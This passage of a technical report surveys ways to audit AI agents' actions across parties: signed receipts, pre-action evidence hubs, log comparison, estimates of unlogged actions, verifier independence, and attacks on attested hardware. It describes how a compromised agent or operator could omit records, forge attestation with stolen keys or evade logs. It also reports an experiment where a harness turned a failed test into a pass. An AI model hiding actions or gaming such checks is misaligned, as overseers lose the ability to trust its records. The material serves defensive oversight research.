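Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that closer study of the agent's own records can't solve this. Suppose that in one history the agency's agent makes two proper purchases. In another it makes the same two and a third, improper one, which it doesn't record. The records are identical, so any rule that reads only those records gives the same verdict on both histories, and the verdict "every purchase was proper" would be wrong in the second. Signatures and outside checkpoints don't help, because they cover the same two entries in both.

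People compared both parties' records before AI agents existed. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system in which each computer in a network keeps a secure record of the messages it sends and receives. If a fault affects an honest computer, the others can eventually prove which computer caused it, and an honest computer can always defend itself against a false accusation. The airline would want this protection against false accusations as much as the user wants proof of who caused a fault.

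### How Sello works

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents in a protocol called Sello. The service an agent calls signs a receipt for the agent's owner, the person or company the agent acts for.

1. The agent presents an authorisation token, a signed file that proves its permission. The token also contains the owner's public encryption key.
2. The service checks the token, then performs or refuses the action.
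3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key and signs the encrypted version with its own.
5. It submits the signed receipt to a public log whose tree heads witnesses cosign.
6. The owner later hashes the token, searches the log for receipts that carry this hash, checks their signatures and inclusion proofs, and decrypts them.

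The owner's key has to be inside the signed token. Otherwise, a compromised agent could give the service a different key, and the owner could not read the receipts.

Figuera assumes an attacker who controls the agent, its operator's machines and the network between them. The attacker can read the whole log and submit anything to it, but doesn't have the services' signing keys or the owner's decryption key. At least one service the agent calls must be honest.

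Under these assumptions, Figuera argues that the attacker can't forge a receipt or alter one unnoticed, that readers of the log can't see what a receipt contains, and that nobody can remove a logged receipt without leaving evidence. The arguments are informal but rest on standard cryptography. The last one doesn't rule out incomplete search results because, as with certificate monitors, valid inclusion proofs don't show that the owner received every matching receipt. The log's operator could sign a statement that the results are complete, but Sello's first version doesn't provide for this.

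A thief with the airline's key could backdate a receipt, so Sello uses the time the log registered it and rejects any receipt registered after the airline revoked the key. Forged receipts registered between the theft and the revocation still pass, and the rule works only if the log is honest.

Receipts take little computing time to create and check. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt was 467 bytes, and an owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. These times exclude network delays, because the test used an imitation log on the same machine. Figuera suggests that a service answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. This avoids delaying the agent, but it also lets a service complete a sale and never submit the receipt.

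Sello would need two additions to settle the flight dispute. The airline's receipt contains only a hash of the agency's request. If the text the agency produces doesn't match the hash, the auditor still has to get the real request from somebody.

The user may also be unable to find or read the airline's receipt. The user's agent called the agency, and the agency's agent called the airline. If the agency's agent presented its own token, the airline encrypted the receipt for the agency, and the user doesn't have the token needed to search for it. Figuera suggests receipts that a regulator can also decrypt, but hasn't built them. The same method could work for the user if the agency's token carried the user's key and the user learned what to search for.

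### Requiring evidence before the purchase

Receipts help only after the wrong ticket has been issued. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that outside bodies confirm certain facts before an agent may act. The proposal is modeled on pharmacies and courts, where a doctor or judge may reason freely but needs specific documents before a decision takes effect.

The agent doesn't hold the credentials for high-risk actions. It declares its intended action to a service called a hub, which returns a random identifier and a list of required facts. The agent then collects a signed statement of each fact from an independent source, called an oracle. Every statement contains an expiry time and the identifier, so the agent can't reuse the statement for another action. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, applies a fixed policy, and either performs the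 action or issues a narrow permission for it. If a statement is missing, the hub refuses.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent can release new software only after separate services confirm that the tests passed, at least two reviewers approved the code and a scan found no serious flaws. For the flight, the user's phone could confirm the price limit, and a fare service the price and class of the ticket. The hub would then refuse to buy business class for a user who had approved only economy. An agency that withheld a document would lose the sale, whereas withholding one from an ordinary audit may protect the agency.

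Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. The hub can verify that an oracle signed a statement but not that the statement is true. A fare may change between the check and the purchase, although short expiry times reduce this risk. Collecting the statements also takes time and may cost too much for routine actions.

The main limitation in the flight example is that the hub checks the action the agent declared, which may not be the one the user wanted. If the agency's agent declares a business-class purchase and the policy requires only a valid price and available seats, the hub will buy the wrong ticket even if every statement is true. The required facts must therefore include the user's own limit. The hub can also be compromised. Outsiders can reproduce its recorded decisions from the signed statements, but an altered hub could buy a ticket without recording it. The paper describes a working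 prototype but reports no measurements.

### Finding where the fare changed

An auditor with records from both sides can compare them at each point where one party handed the job to another.

| Handover | Sender's record | Receiver's record |
|---|---|---|
| User's agent to agency | "cheapest fare" | "cheapest fare" |
| Agency to airline | "cheapest fare" | "business class" |
| Airline to agency | Business-class ticket | Business-class ticket |

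The first row clears the user's agent, since the agency agrees that it received a request for the cheapest fare. The fare changed in the second row, so either the agency asked for business class and recorded something else, or the airline received a request for the cheapest fare and recorded something else. The airline's signature on its own record doesn't show which happened, because the airline earns more from business class.

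Each side needs the other's signature to prove what was requested. If the agency's agent signed its request and the airline kept it, the airline can prove that the agency asked for business class. If the airline returned a signed receipt for a "cheapest fare" request, the agency can prove that it asked for the cheapest fare. An agent system should therefore have the sender sign each request and the receiver sign a receipt.

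*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that a signature proves which key acted, but not that a human intended the specific action. So a signed request for business class doesn't show that anybody at the agency wanted it. It does show that the change was made at the agency, which is enough to decide whom the user should ask for a refund.

In practice an auditor may have both records of the request, only one, or neither.

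| Records of the agency's request | What the auditor may infer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Both exist and agree | The request had this content, unless both parties are lying | Whether the agency and airline agreed on a false story |
| Both exist and conflict | At least one record is wrong | Which one, unless a party holds the other's signature |
| Only the airline's exists | The agency's records are incomplete, or the airline's record is false | Whether the agency hid or lost its copy, or somebody else used its account |
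| Only the agency's exists | The airline's records are incomplete, or the request never arrived | Whether the airline discarded it or the agency invented it |
| Neither exists | Nothing about the wording of the request | Everything except what the ticket and payment show |

A missing record is evidence only if the auditor knows that the log it should be in is complete. Zhao gives the example of an invented company whose policy requires a person to approve every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the company. The auditor can compare the agent's log, the mail server's log and a separate log of approvals. For one email, all three match, so the email met the policy. For another, the mail server's log shows a delivery, but the approval log, which is complete for the period, has no approval. This email contradicts the company's claim that it always follows the policy.

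A third email also has no recorded approval, but the company lost the approval log for that hour. Zhao calls this undecidable because the approval may have existed. The mail server recorded a fourth email that is missing from the agent's log. This is undecidable too, because a person may have sent it from the same account.

The same reasoning applies if the agency says the user agreed to pay more. The auditor can reject that claim if a complete approval log contains no such agreement. If the log has a gap on the day of the purchase, the auditor should report the gap and not treat it as proof against the agency. General claims are also much easier to disprove than to prove. One unapproved business-class ticket disproves the agency's claim that it always respects customers' limits, but confirming the claim requires evidence about every purchase.

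### How to find omitted records

Sequence numbers are the simplest way to detect missing records. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent recorders at five points, including calls to the model, calls to tools and delegations to other agents. Each recorder numbers the entries on its own channel. As in Emirdag's draft, which also uses sequence numbers, an action that never gets a number leaves no gap in the sequence.

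Hash chains protect earlier records, but *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that a chain still verifies after losing its latest entries. Another party therefore has to keep a recent hash from the chain or a count of its entries.

An expected-event list can reveal a missing record even when nobody numbered it. For computer networks, *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a "completion contract". It lists in advance every observation needed to show that a task succeeded, where each must come from and how recent it must be. To confirm a link between two routers, for example, the contract requires an observation from each end. A contract for the flight might require:

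- the request, from the user's agent and the agency;
- the instruction, from the agency and the airline;
- the payment, from the agency and its bank;
- the sale, from the airline.

An auditor with this list would notice that the airline's copy of the instruction was missing, but the list wouldn't help them find a second ticket that nobody expected the agent to buy.

Comparing an agent's record with counterpart records can reveal missing, invented or altered entries if the auditor searches in both directions. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between harness and model and of the programs that ran. An item only in the ledger is an omission from the harness's record, and an item only in the harness's record is an invention or an alteration. With the rules fixed before the test, this comparison found 64 of 66 planted changes and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.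 It also found gaps in 15 of those 84, where SWE-agent had dropped calls. In an earlier set of changes, one model that read records without the ledger noticed only 49%.

Each item in the ledger should match only one entry in the record. Dai and colleagues showed another model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. All 35 attempts that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded until the researchers stopped two entries from matching the same ledger item. In the flight dispute, an auditor without this rule might accept two charges because both match the same receipt.

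The second record also has to capture the event itself, not just messages about it. In another test, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before either the model or the record received the result, so the ledger of messages also contained the false result. Only the log of the programs exposed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs where the test had failed. Similarly, an airline's booking system provides better evidence than a copy of the agency's outgoing messages because it records the sale itself. Comparison still misses an omission that both records share, as *DFAH-Bench* (2026) notes after a smaller test in which comparison found every planted omission.

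Even actions missing from every record leave some statistical trace. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, adapts a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose 60 of the agency's purchases appear both in its logs and in the airline's current bookings. Another 15 appear only in the logs, perhaps because customers cancelled them, and 12 appear only in the bookings. The bookings contain 60 of the 75 logged purchases, or 80%. If they also contain 80% of the purchases the logs missed, those 12 are 80% of 15, so about three purchases appear nowhere. In general,

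```
missing from both = (only in logs × only in bookings) / in both
```

Theodoro tested a version of this on a live system that lost records when its parts failed. The estimated range included the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. When the estimate used two activity logs without a record of the final state, the range included the true number in only 10 runs, because the same failures affected both logs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 planned runs for technical faults. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 89.7%, too low to show that the method meets its 90% target.

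The estimate assumes that the two sources miss actions independently. In a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't show, the range included the true number only 19% of the time, and the output gave almost no warning. A dishonest agency would hide the purchases that the final state can't show. The method is therefore better for measuring accidental losses, and even then it can't identify which purchase is missing.

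A shared record file can lose many entries by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one such file silently lost 9.66% of its entries when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. An auditor who finds a gap in a file like this should check for this fault before suggesting fraud.

### If the airline refuses to sign

No service currently issues Sello receipts, and Figuera accepts that services have no reason to. The airline may even have a reason to refuse, because a receipt could force it to pay a refund.

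Supporters reply that buyers could make receipts a condition of payment. Figuera suggests that payment systems for agents withhold payment from services that issue no receipt. *RAILS*, a proposed clearing system for purchases by agents, accepts signed receipts from outside services as evidence. But *RAILS* (2026) warns that an obligation can go unmet even when every call has a valid record. For example, a clearing system that checked only for a receipt would pay for the business-class ticket.

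If the agency pays before the airline signs a receipt, or the airline signs before the agency pays, the side that went first may get nothing in return. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner describe this problem and how a trusted third party can prevent it by collecting both items before passing them on. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a protocol that ensures either both sides get the other's signature or neither does, and that needs the third party only if one side cheats or crashes. It could protect the agency and the airline, but only if the airline agrees to exchange signatures.

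The EU AI Act, as currently worded, doesn't require receipts, but Figuera hopes that its logging duties will create demand for them. According to Zhao, those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

An agent can also avoid leaving receipts by using services that don't issue them, or by acting without calling any service. Figuera proposes having a group of services send the owner regular signals during a task, so that silence would suggest interference. This is only a sketch, and an operator who controls the network could block the signals too. A simpler rule for the flight would be to let the agency's agent buy only from airlines that issue receipts. A missing receipt would then breach the agreement, whoever caused it.

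### Collusion and privacy

The agency and the airline could also agree to sign the same false request for business class. Figuera acknowledges that one receipt can't expose this and suggests looking for receipts from other services involved in the purchase. The bank's receipt would confirm the price but wouldn't show what the user had asked for. The most useful record is the agency's signed receipt for the user's original request, issued before any dispute arose. If it records "cheapest fare", the agency can't later blame the user without contradicting a receipt it signed.

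Receipts also reveal information about the user, mainly through the public log. The airline learns nothing new by signing a receipt, because it already has to see the request it fulfils. Sello encrypts each receipt's body but leaves the token's hash and the signing key's identity readable in the log. If the agent uses one token with an airline, a hotel and a clinic, any reader of the log can see that the same agent called all three, and roughly when. A service that received the token can also tell whose agent it was.

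Figuera suggests private information retrieval, a way to search a database without revealing the search. That would hide the owner's searches from the log's operator, but it wouldn't stop anyone else from grouping the receipts. Using a separate token for each service would prevent that grouping, but the owner would then have to keep every token to find the receipts again.

The identifiers that link audit records across companies create a similar problem. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting them so that only chosen auditors can read them, or using a different identifier with each service. Either measure would stop the airline from connecting the flight to the user's other activities, but the user would then need an auditor who holds the key or the list of matching identifiers to connect the airline's record to the agency's.

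## Are the extra parties really independent?

The auditor of the flight booking can ask three verifiers, read three logs, require cosignatures from five of seven witnesses, or compare the airline's record with the agency's. Each option takes more resources than using one verifier and one log, which is worthwhile only if a single event can't corrupt several parties at once. The earlier figure of 0.7% for an attacker who needs to corrupt two of three verifiers assumed that their risks were independent. But if two of them rent servers from the same cloud provider, an attacker who steals the right administrator's password there may gain control of both.

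### What separate parties may share

| Shared item | How one event reaches several parties | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Processor vendor | A flaw in one chip design exposes every machine that uses it | The agency, a verifier and the log all use the same model of chip |
| Signing root, the key at the top of a chain of certificates | A thief who copies it can vouch for devices that don't exist | Every verifier checks the agency's chip against one manufacturer's root |
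| Cloud host | An intruder or employee can reach several customers' machines | Two verifiers go offline on the day of the purchase |
| Software library | One bug produces the same wrong verdict everywhere | Two services run Veraison, and both accept Monday's evidence on Thursday |
| Source of reference values | One false value misleads everyone who copies it | All three verifiers download the developer's list |
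| Legal jurisdiction | One court or government can give orders to all of them | Every log operator receives the same order to withhold a record |
| Owner | One manager can instruct several companies | The three witnesses in Sigsum's policy have the same parent company |
| Paymaster | One customer can reward the verdicts it likes | The booking agency pays all three verifiers |

An auditor can't remove every item on this list. Verifiers that judge the same chip all depend on its manufacturer to vouch for the chip's key. Who pays the verifiers is easier to change but also easier to overlook, because a customer can pressure them by threatening to take its business elsewhere, without breaking into their systems.

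Shared ownership matters for witnesses too. Requiring cosignatures from five of seven witnesses protects against two dishonest witnesses but not three, so a company that controls three can help the log's operator show a split view.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose again that each of three verifiers has a 5% chance of compromise. Part of that risk now comes from a shared cause that compromises all three at once, and the rest strikes each verifier independently. Reliability engineers call this a beta-factor model. If s is the shared part of the risk, then

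```
c = 0.05 × s                     chance of the shared event
q = (0.05 − c) / (1 − c)         each verifier's remaining risk
P = c + (1 − c) × (3q²(1 − q) + q³)
```

P is the chance that an attacker controls at least two of the three. If a tenth of the risk is shared, c is 0.005 and q is about 0.045, so P is about 1.1%. The same method works for a three-out-of-five rule.

| Part of the risk that is shared | Attacker controls 2 of 3 | Attacker controls 3 of 5 |
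|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| A tenth | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Half | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

With no shared risk, moving from three verifiers to five makes the attack about six times less likely. If half the risk is shared, the two extra verifiers barely lower the risk, because P can never fall below c. An auditor would then do better to keep three verifiers and remove shared causes. Reducing the shared part from half to a tenth lowers the risk from 2.7% to 1.1%.

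A shared cause can do this damage even if it affects only two of the three verifiers. Suppose two of them share half their risk and the third shares nothing with either. The attacker's chance is then about 2.8%, slightly worse than when all three share half, because the shared event still compromises the two verifiers the attacker needs, and the third keeps its full 5% risk of separate compromise. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the auditor therefore has to examine every pair for shared risks.

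The 5% figure and the shared parts are illustrative. The model is also crude, since a real event might compromise one customer of a cloud provider but not another.

### Programs that failed together

The best-known test of independence comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system accepts the answer that most versions give. Its advocates expected the teams to make mistakes independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption experimentally.

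Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

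The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their published rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the possible arrangements. The common failures involved programs from both universities, so attending the same university doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and that different people get those parts wrong.

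Voting still helped. The rates below come from the experiment, except for the last, which follows from the individual failure counts.

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | About 700 |
| Majority of three programs, observed | About 40 |
| Majority of three programs, if failures were independent | About 1 |

A vote among three programs therefore cut failures to about a seventeenth, when independence would have cut them to less than a five-hundredth.

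Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students objected that the programs were small, that the student programmers had followed no rigorous development process, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also cited their own later experiment, in which identical faults were rare. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a vote fails only if the wrong answers match. That objection is weaker for verifiers, because two wrong yes-or-no verdicts on the same evidence always match.

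In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They added that the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided, and that different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A NASA team led by David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*).

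Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied. Their experiment also tested honest mistakes, so it doesn't show how often one attacker can corrupt several services. But there is a similar case among verifiers, where two separate projects, Veraison and Keylime, both accepted old evidence because of errors in how they handled nonces. An auditor who had asked one service running Veraison and another running Keylime might have received two wrong approvals.

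Writing separate versions of a program used to be expensive, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to experiment with many versions again. An auditor could commission three verifiers this way, but if the same model wrote all three, they would share an author, unlike Knight and Leveson's programs.

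### Attacks on attested hardware

Even independent verifiers depend on the chip that signs the evidence. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected hardware that most servers use for attestation. Intel sells two kinds, SGX for parts of programs and TDX for whole virtual machines. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia offers similar protection for GPUs.

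| Attack | Products affected | Outcome | Access needed | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Faked attestation reports | Tampering with memory modules, using equipment worth under $10 | AMD issued a security bulletin |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Stolen attestation key | Physical access to the server, equipment under $1,000 | Intel called it out of scope |
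| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX on the same processors, and AMD SEV-SNP | Protected memory exposed to reading and alteration | Physical access, equipment under $50 | Both called it out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX on newer Xeon processors, AMD SEV-SNP, and indirectly Nvidia's GPU protection | Keys stolen from fully updated machines | Physical access and control of the operating system, equipment under $1,000 | Both called it out of scope |
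| BadFuse (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan processors | Forged reports for any firmware version | No physical access, but full control of the host and its firmware | AMD's expert saw no need for action |

The low prices matter because some companies had argued that such attacks required an expensive laboratory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment, and they built their own from second-hand parts. The costs for WireTap and Battering RAM come from The Hacker News (2025), and the cost for BadRAM comes from the researchers' statement in ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*.

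Chuang and colleagues could use a key from one genuine Intel machine to sign false evidence on any computer. They also ran AI workloads with no protection and passed Nvidia's attestation check by presenting the attestation of a GPU in a different computer. On AMD, they instead extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

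Intel and AMD don't dispute that the physical attacks work. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and it declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. It added that an optional mode on some newer processors gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position after the TEE.fail attack, according to its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD planned no mitigations for either attack that affected its chips, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

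A vendor can still fix a problem it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for another attack that required physical access. TEE.fail is harder to fix because the weakness lies in the processor's memory encryption. Intel has indicated that no update can change this on current processors, and Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

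The BadFuse attack weakens the assumption that a locked data centre is enough. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which a Milan processor derives its signing keys, so an administrator who controls the server remotely could forge its reports. The finding covers only Milan, AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. AMD's internal expert reasoned that the attack depends on a flaw the company had already disclosed, but an auditor still has to decide whether to believe evidence from a Milan server.

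The vendors' position is reasonable for a bank that rents a server from a cloud provider it trusts, but in an agent audit the agency may own the server and have a reason to deceive the auditor. Chuang and colleagues describe the same mismatch in blockchain services that use protected hardware to avoid trusting whoever runs it. They advise that "users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud".

### Why re-appraisal passes forged evidence

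In the earlier toy example, the agency needed the chip's signature over 399, the approved value, to hide its altered booking agent. An agency that has stolen the signing key can run the altered agent and sign 399 itself. The example used a TPM, but the same reasoning applies to the processors in the table.

The auditor then repeats the appraisal and finds nothing wrong. The signature is valid, the manufacturer's certificate is genuine, and the evidence contains the right nonce. The event log gives 399, and the agent's measurement matches the value that three organisations obtained by rebuilding the program from source. All these checks depend on the assumption that only the protected hardware can use the key.

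Adding verifiers doesn't protect against forged evidence, because they all receive the same evidence. If there is a 1% chance that the agency has forged it, the chance of a false approval under the 2-of-3 rule rises from 0.7% to about 1.7%, even if the verifiers are fully independent. With a hundred verifiers, it would still be at least 1%.

The attacks also weaken the attested log, in which approved software refuses to sign two entries for the same position. Chuang and colleagues took a private key directly from a protected application. The custodian's staff have physical access to the log's server, so a bribed custodian with the same skills might extract the log's signing key and issue both receipts for number 7.

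The other parties' records survive this kind of failure because the airline's signed receipt and the user's copy of the original message do not depend on the agency's chip. These records can still show where the request changed, but not which software changed it.

### Reducing what the parties share

Using processors from different vendors would help against BadFuse, which affects one generation of one company's chips. It would help less against TEE.fail, which affects nearly all server products on sale because Intel and AMD use similar memory encryption. Mixing vendors also protects the verifiers and logs more than the agent. The agent that bought the ticket ran on one machine, so three verifiers on three brands of chip would still be checking evidence from that machine.

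Another defence is to require evidence from more than one root of trust. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which the processor's evidence attests to a TPM at the data centre, and the data centre's operator certifies that TPM. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes this as combining the chip manufacturer's root with the operator's. An agency that has stolen an Intel key from a server in its own office would still lack the operator's certificate.

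A simpler approach is to publish who owns each machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. An owner, cloud provider or fleet manager signs the statement, and the verifier checks that the platform identifier in it matches the one in the evidence. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) extends the idea to AMD and Arm chips. The check adds about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware, compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds for getting signed evidence from a TPM.

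Such a statement helps only if the right organisation signs it. If the booking agency certifies its own server, the auditor learns that the machine belongs to the one company with a motive to open it. A certificate from a cloud provider is better, because the agency's staff can't walk into the provider's data centre. But it also makes the provider a new shared cause of failure, since one corrupt technician there could attack the server while the certificate remained valid.

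Ownership can also change. Intel's software makes these statements valid for five years by default, and Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods because the format has no built-in way to revoke them. If a provider sold a two-year-old server to the agency, the provider's statement about it could remain valid for another three years. Sakurai's design includes a revocation list, which works if the provider updates it and the verifier checks it.

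A public history is more useful than a current certificate when an audit in December examines a purchase made in June. Sakurai describes a registry run by the Proof of Cloud Alliance, whose members verify the locations of particular chips and record them in a signed list that only grows. Additions need a majority vote. Sakurai objects that physical inspections and shared decisions are expensive, but the registry could show an auditor where the agency's chip was when an inspector last saw it.

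These measures address the hardware and the host, but not who owns or pays the verifiers. To address that, the user's side, the agency and the airline could each choose and pay for one verifier, so that no single customer controls two votes. Each verifier would still have a reason to please its own client, and the agency and the airline could collude against the user, so a regulator or court might need to appoint the verifiers in an important case.

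### How an auditor could test for independence

The cheapest test is to write down what each party depends on and compare every pair. These three verifiers are invented:

| | Verifier A | Verifier B | Verifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor vendor | Intel | AMD | Intel |
| Cloud host | North | South | South |
| Verifier software | Veraison | Veraison | Its own |
| Reference values | Developer's list | Its own rebuild | Developer's list |
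| Paymaster | Agency | Agency | Consumer group |

In every row, two of the three verifiers have the same entry. A 2-of-3 rule fails when two verifiers fail, so this arrangement has five potential single points of failure, even though no row has the same entry three times. Changing C's cloud host would remove one of them and cost less than hiring two more verifiers.

An auditor can also measure whether verifiers make the same mistakes, much as Knight and Leveson did. Suppose the auditor sends two verifiers the same 1,000 pieces of bad evidence, some old, some altered and some with unapproved measurements. One verifier approves 40 and the other 50. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve about 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 2 pieces. If both approve 20, they share a weakness, and the auditor can examine those 20 to find it.

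Outage and update records provide further clues. Verifiers that go offline within the same minute probably share a host or a supplier. If the verifiers all add a new reference value moments after the developer publishes it, they are probably copying the developer's list, since rebuilding from source takes time.

None of these tests can detect a bribe or a secret owner. Waiting for real compromises isn't practical either. If each verifier has a 5% chance of being compromised each year, an auditor who watched 20 groups of three for ten years would expect about 1.5 cases of two or more being compromised in the same year if the risks were independent, and about 5.4 if half the risk were shared. Chance alone could hide that difference, and the services would have changed long before the study ended. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical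 Software Reliability*, arguing that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

Most of the information an auditor would need is not public. Ayer lists 23 certificate log failures and their causes, but attestation verifiers have no comparable public record, so any figure for their yearly risk is a guess. The sample TRACE record contains its verifier's address, but an auditor can't determine from it who owns the service, where it runs or who supplies its reference values. Verifiers could publish those facts with little effort.

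The number of stolen hardware keys is harder to discover. A server owner who extracts a key has no reason to report it, and evidence signed with that key looks the same as evidence from an uncompromised machine.

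## Is it enough to detect a compromise afterwards?

A server's owner can extract a hardware key, and the auditor may not learn of it until months later. Whether that is soon enough depends on what the agent did in the meantime. An airline can refund a ticket the agent bought, but a bank often can't recover a payment once the recipient has moved the money.

Some designs therefore require enough parties to agree before anything proceeds. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub buys nothing until it has every required statement, and an auditor who requires five of seven cosignatures rejects any tree head with fewer. Other designs let the purchase and the record go through and check for problems later by comparing logs, re-appraising evidence or searching for receipts. Kühlewind and Birkholz call their kind of auditing "inherently post-hoc".

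Rejecting a record doesn't undo the action it describes. If an auditor rejects a poorly witnessed record a week after the purchase, the airline already has the money. Cosignatures can stop a purchase only if the airline or the bank waits for them before acting.

### A cancellable ticket and an irreversible payment

The ticket in the flight dispute is non-cancellable. Suppose instead that the user can cancel it within 24 hours for a full refund, and compare that ticket with an irreversible bank transfer.

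| Check | Longest time from fault to discovery | Cancellable ticket | Irreversible payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hub demands signed facts before the purchase | None, if a fact is missing | Never bought | Never sent |
| The airline and the bank wait for five of seven cosignatures | None, for a split view | Never sold | Never sent |
| A trusted machine writes to the log every 5 seconds | About 5 seconds, for a split view | User can cancel | Too late, unless the bank waits |
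| An auditor compares three logs once a day | 25 hours, for a missing record | An hour too late | Too late |
| An auditor re-appraises the evidence after a complaint | Six months, if the purchase was in June and the audit is in December | Too late | Too late |

The 25 hours consist of the hour that a log may take to register a record and the day between comparisons. In general, if D is the registration time, C the interval between comparisons and W the period in which the user can cancel, later detection is enough only if

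```
D + C  <  W
```

Comparing the logs every 12 hours would cut the total to 13 hours and leave the user 11 hours to cancel. No interval is short enough for the transfer, because W is zero.

Checking beforehand costs money, so it isn't worth doing for every purchase. Suppose a compromise spoils one in 10,000 purchases of €2,000 each. The average loss per purchase is €0.02 if refunds recover 90% of the money, and €0.20 if nothing can be recovered. A check that costs €0.05 would then pay for itself on irreversible transfers but not on refundable tickets. Requiring signatures before each purchase also lets a hostile witness or verifier delay honest purchases by refusing to sign.

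A bank could avoid the choice by reserving the money immediately and releasing it after somebody compares the logs. This makes the payment reversible for a day, if the airline agrees to wait.

In PeerReview, computers keep secure records of each other's messages. Haeberlen and colleagues, who designed the system, write that accountability alone isn't enough where a fault does serious and irrecoverable damage, such as a cash machine paying out money. The alternative is to run several copies of a service and let the honest ones outvote the faulty ones. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, by the same three researchers, notes that this approach can tolerate only a limited number of faults. The limit is typically just under a third of the copies. Detection helps here too, because an operator who finds and repairs faulty copies quickly can stay within the limit.

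### Which faults an auditor can prove

PeerReview separates computers that others have "exposed", because they hold proof of misbehaviour, from computers that they merely "suspect", because no answer has come. Applied to the agency's instruction to the airline, it works like this:

1. The agency enters the instruction in its own hash-chained log. It sends the instruction together with a signed statement of the entry's number and hash.
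2. The airline enters the instruction and the agency's statement in its log, and returns a signed acknowledgement with the number and hash of its own entry.
3. Each side passes the other's signed statement to a group of checkers assigned to that other side.
4. The checkers ask each company for all the log entries between the lowest and highest numbers they have seen. If the entries don't reproduce every signed hash, the company has altered its log or kept two versions.
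5. The checkers replay the recorded inputs through a reference copy of the company's program and compare the outputs with the log.

A mismatch in step 4 or 5 is proof, because anyone can repeat the calculation on the signed data. If the airline doesn't acknowledge the instruction, that isn't proof, because a lost message or a slow machine looks the same as a refusal. The agency then gives the instruction to the airline's checkers, who forward it and mark the airline as suspected. The airline can clear itself at any time by acknowledging the instruction, but this creates a signed record that it received "cheapest fare". Until it does, other companies can decline to deal with it.

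Haeberlen and colleagues prove that an honest computer is never exposed and does not stay suspected forever. The guarantee of catching faulty computers requires at least one honest checker for each.

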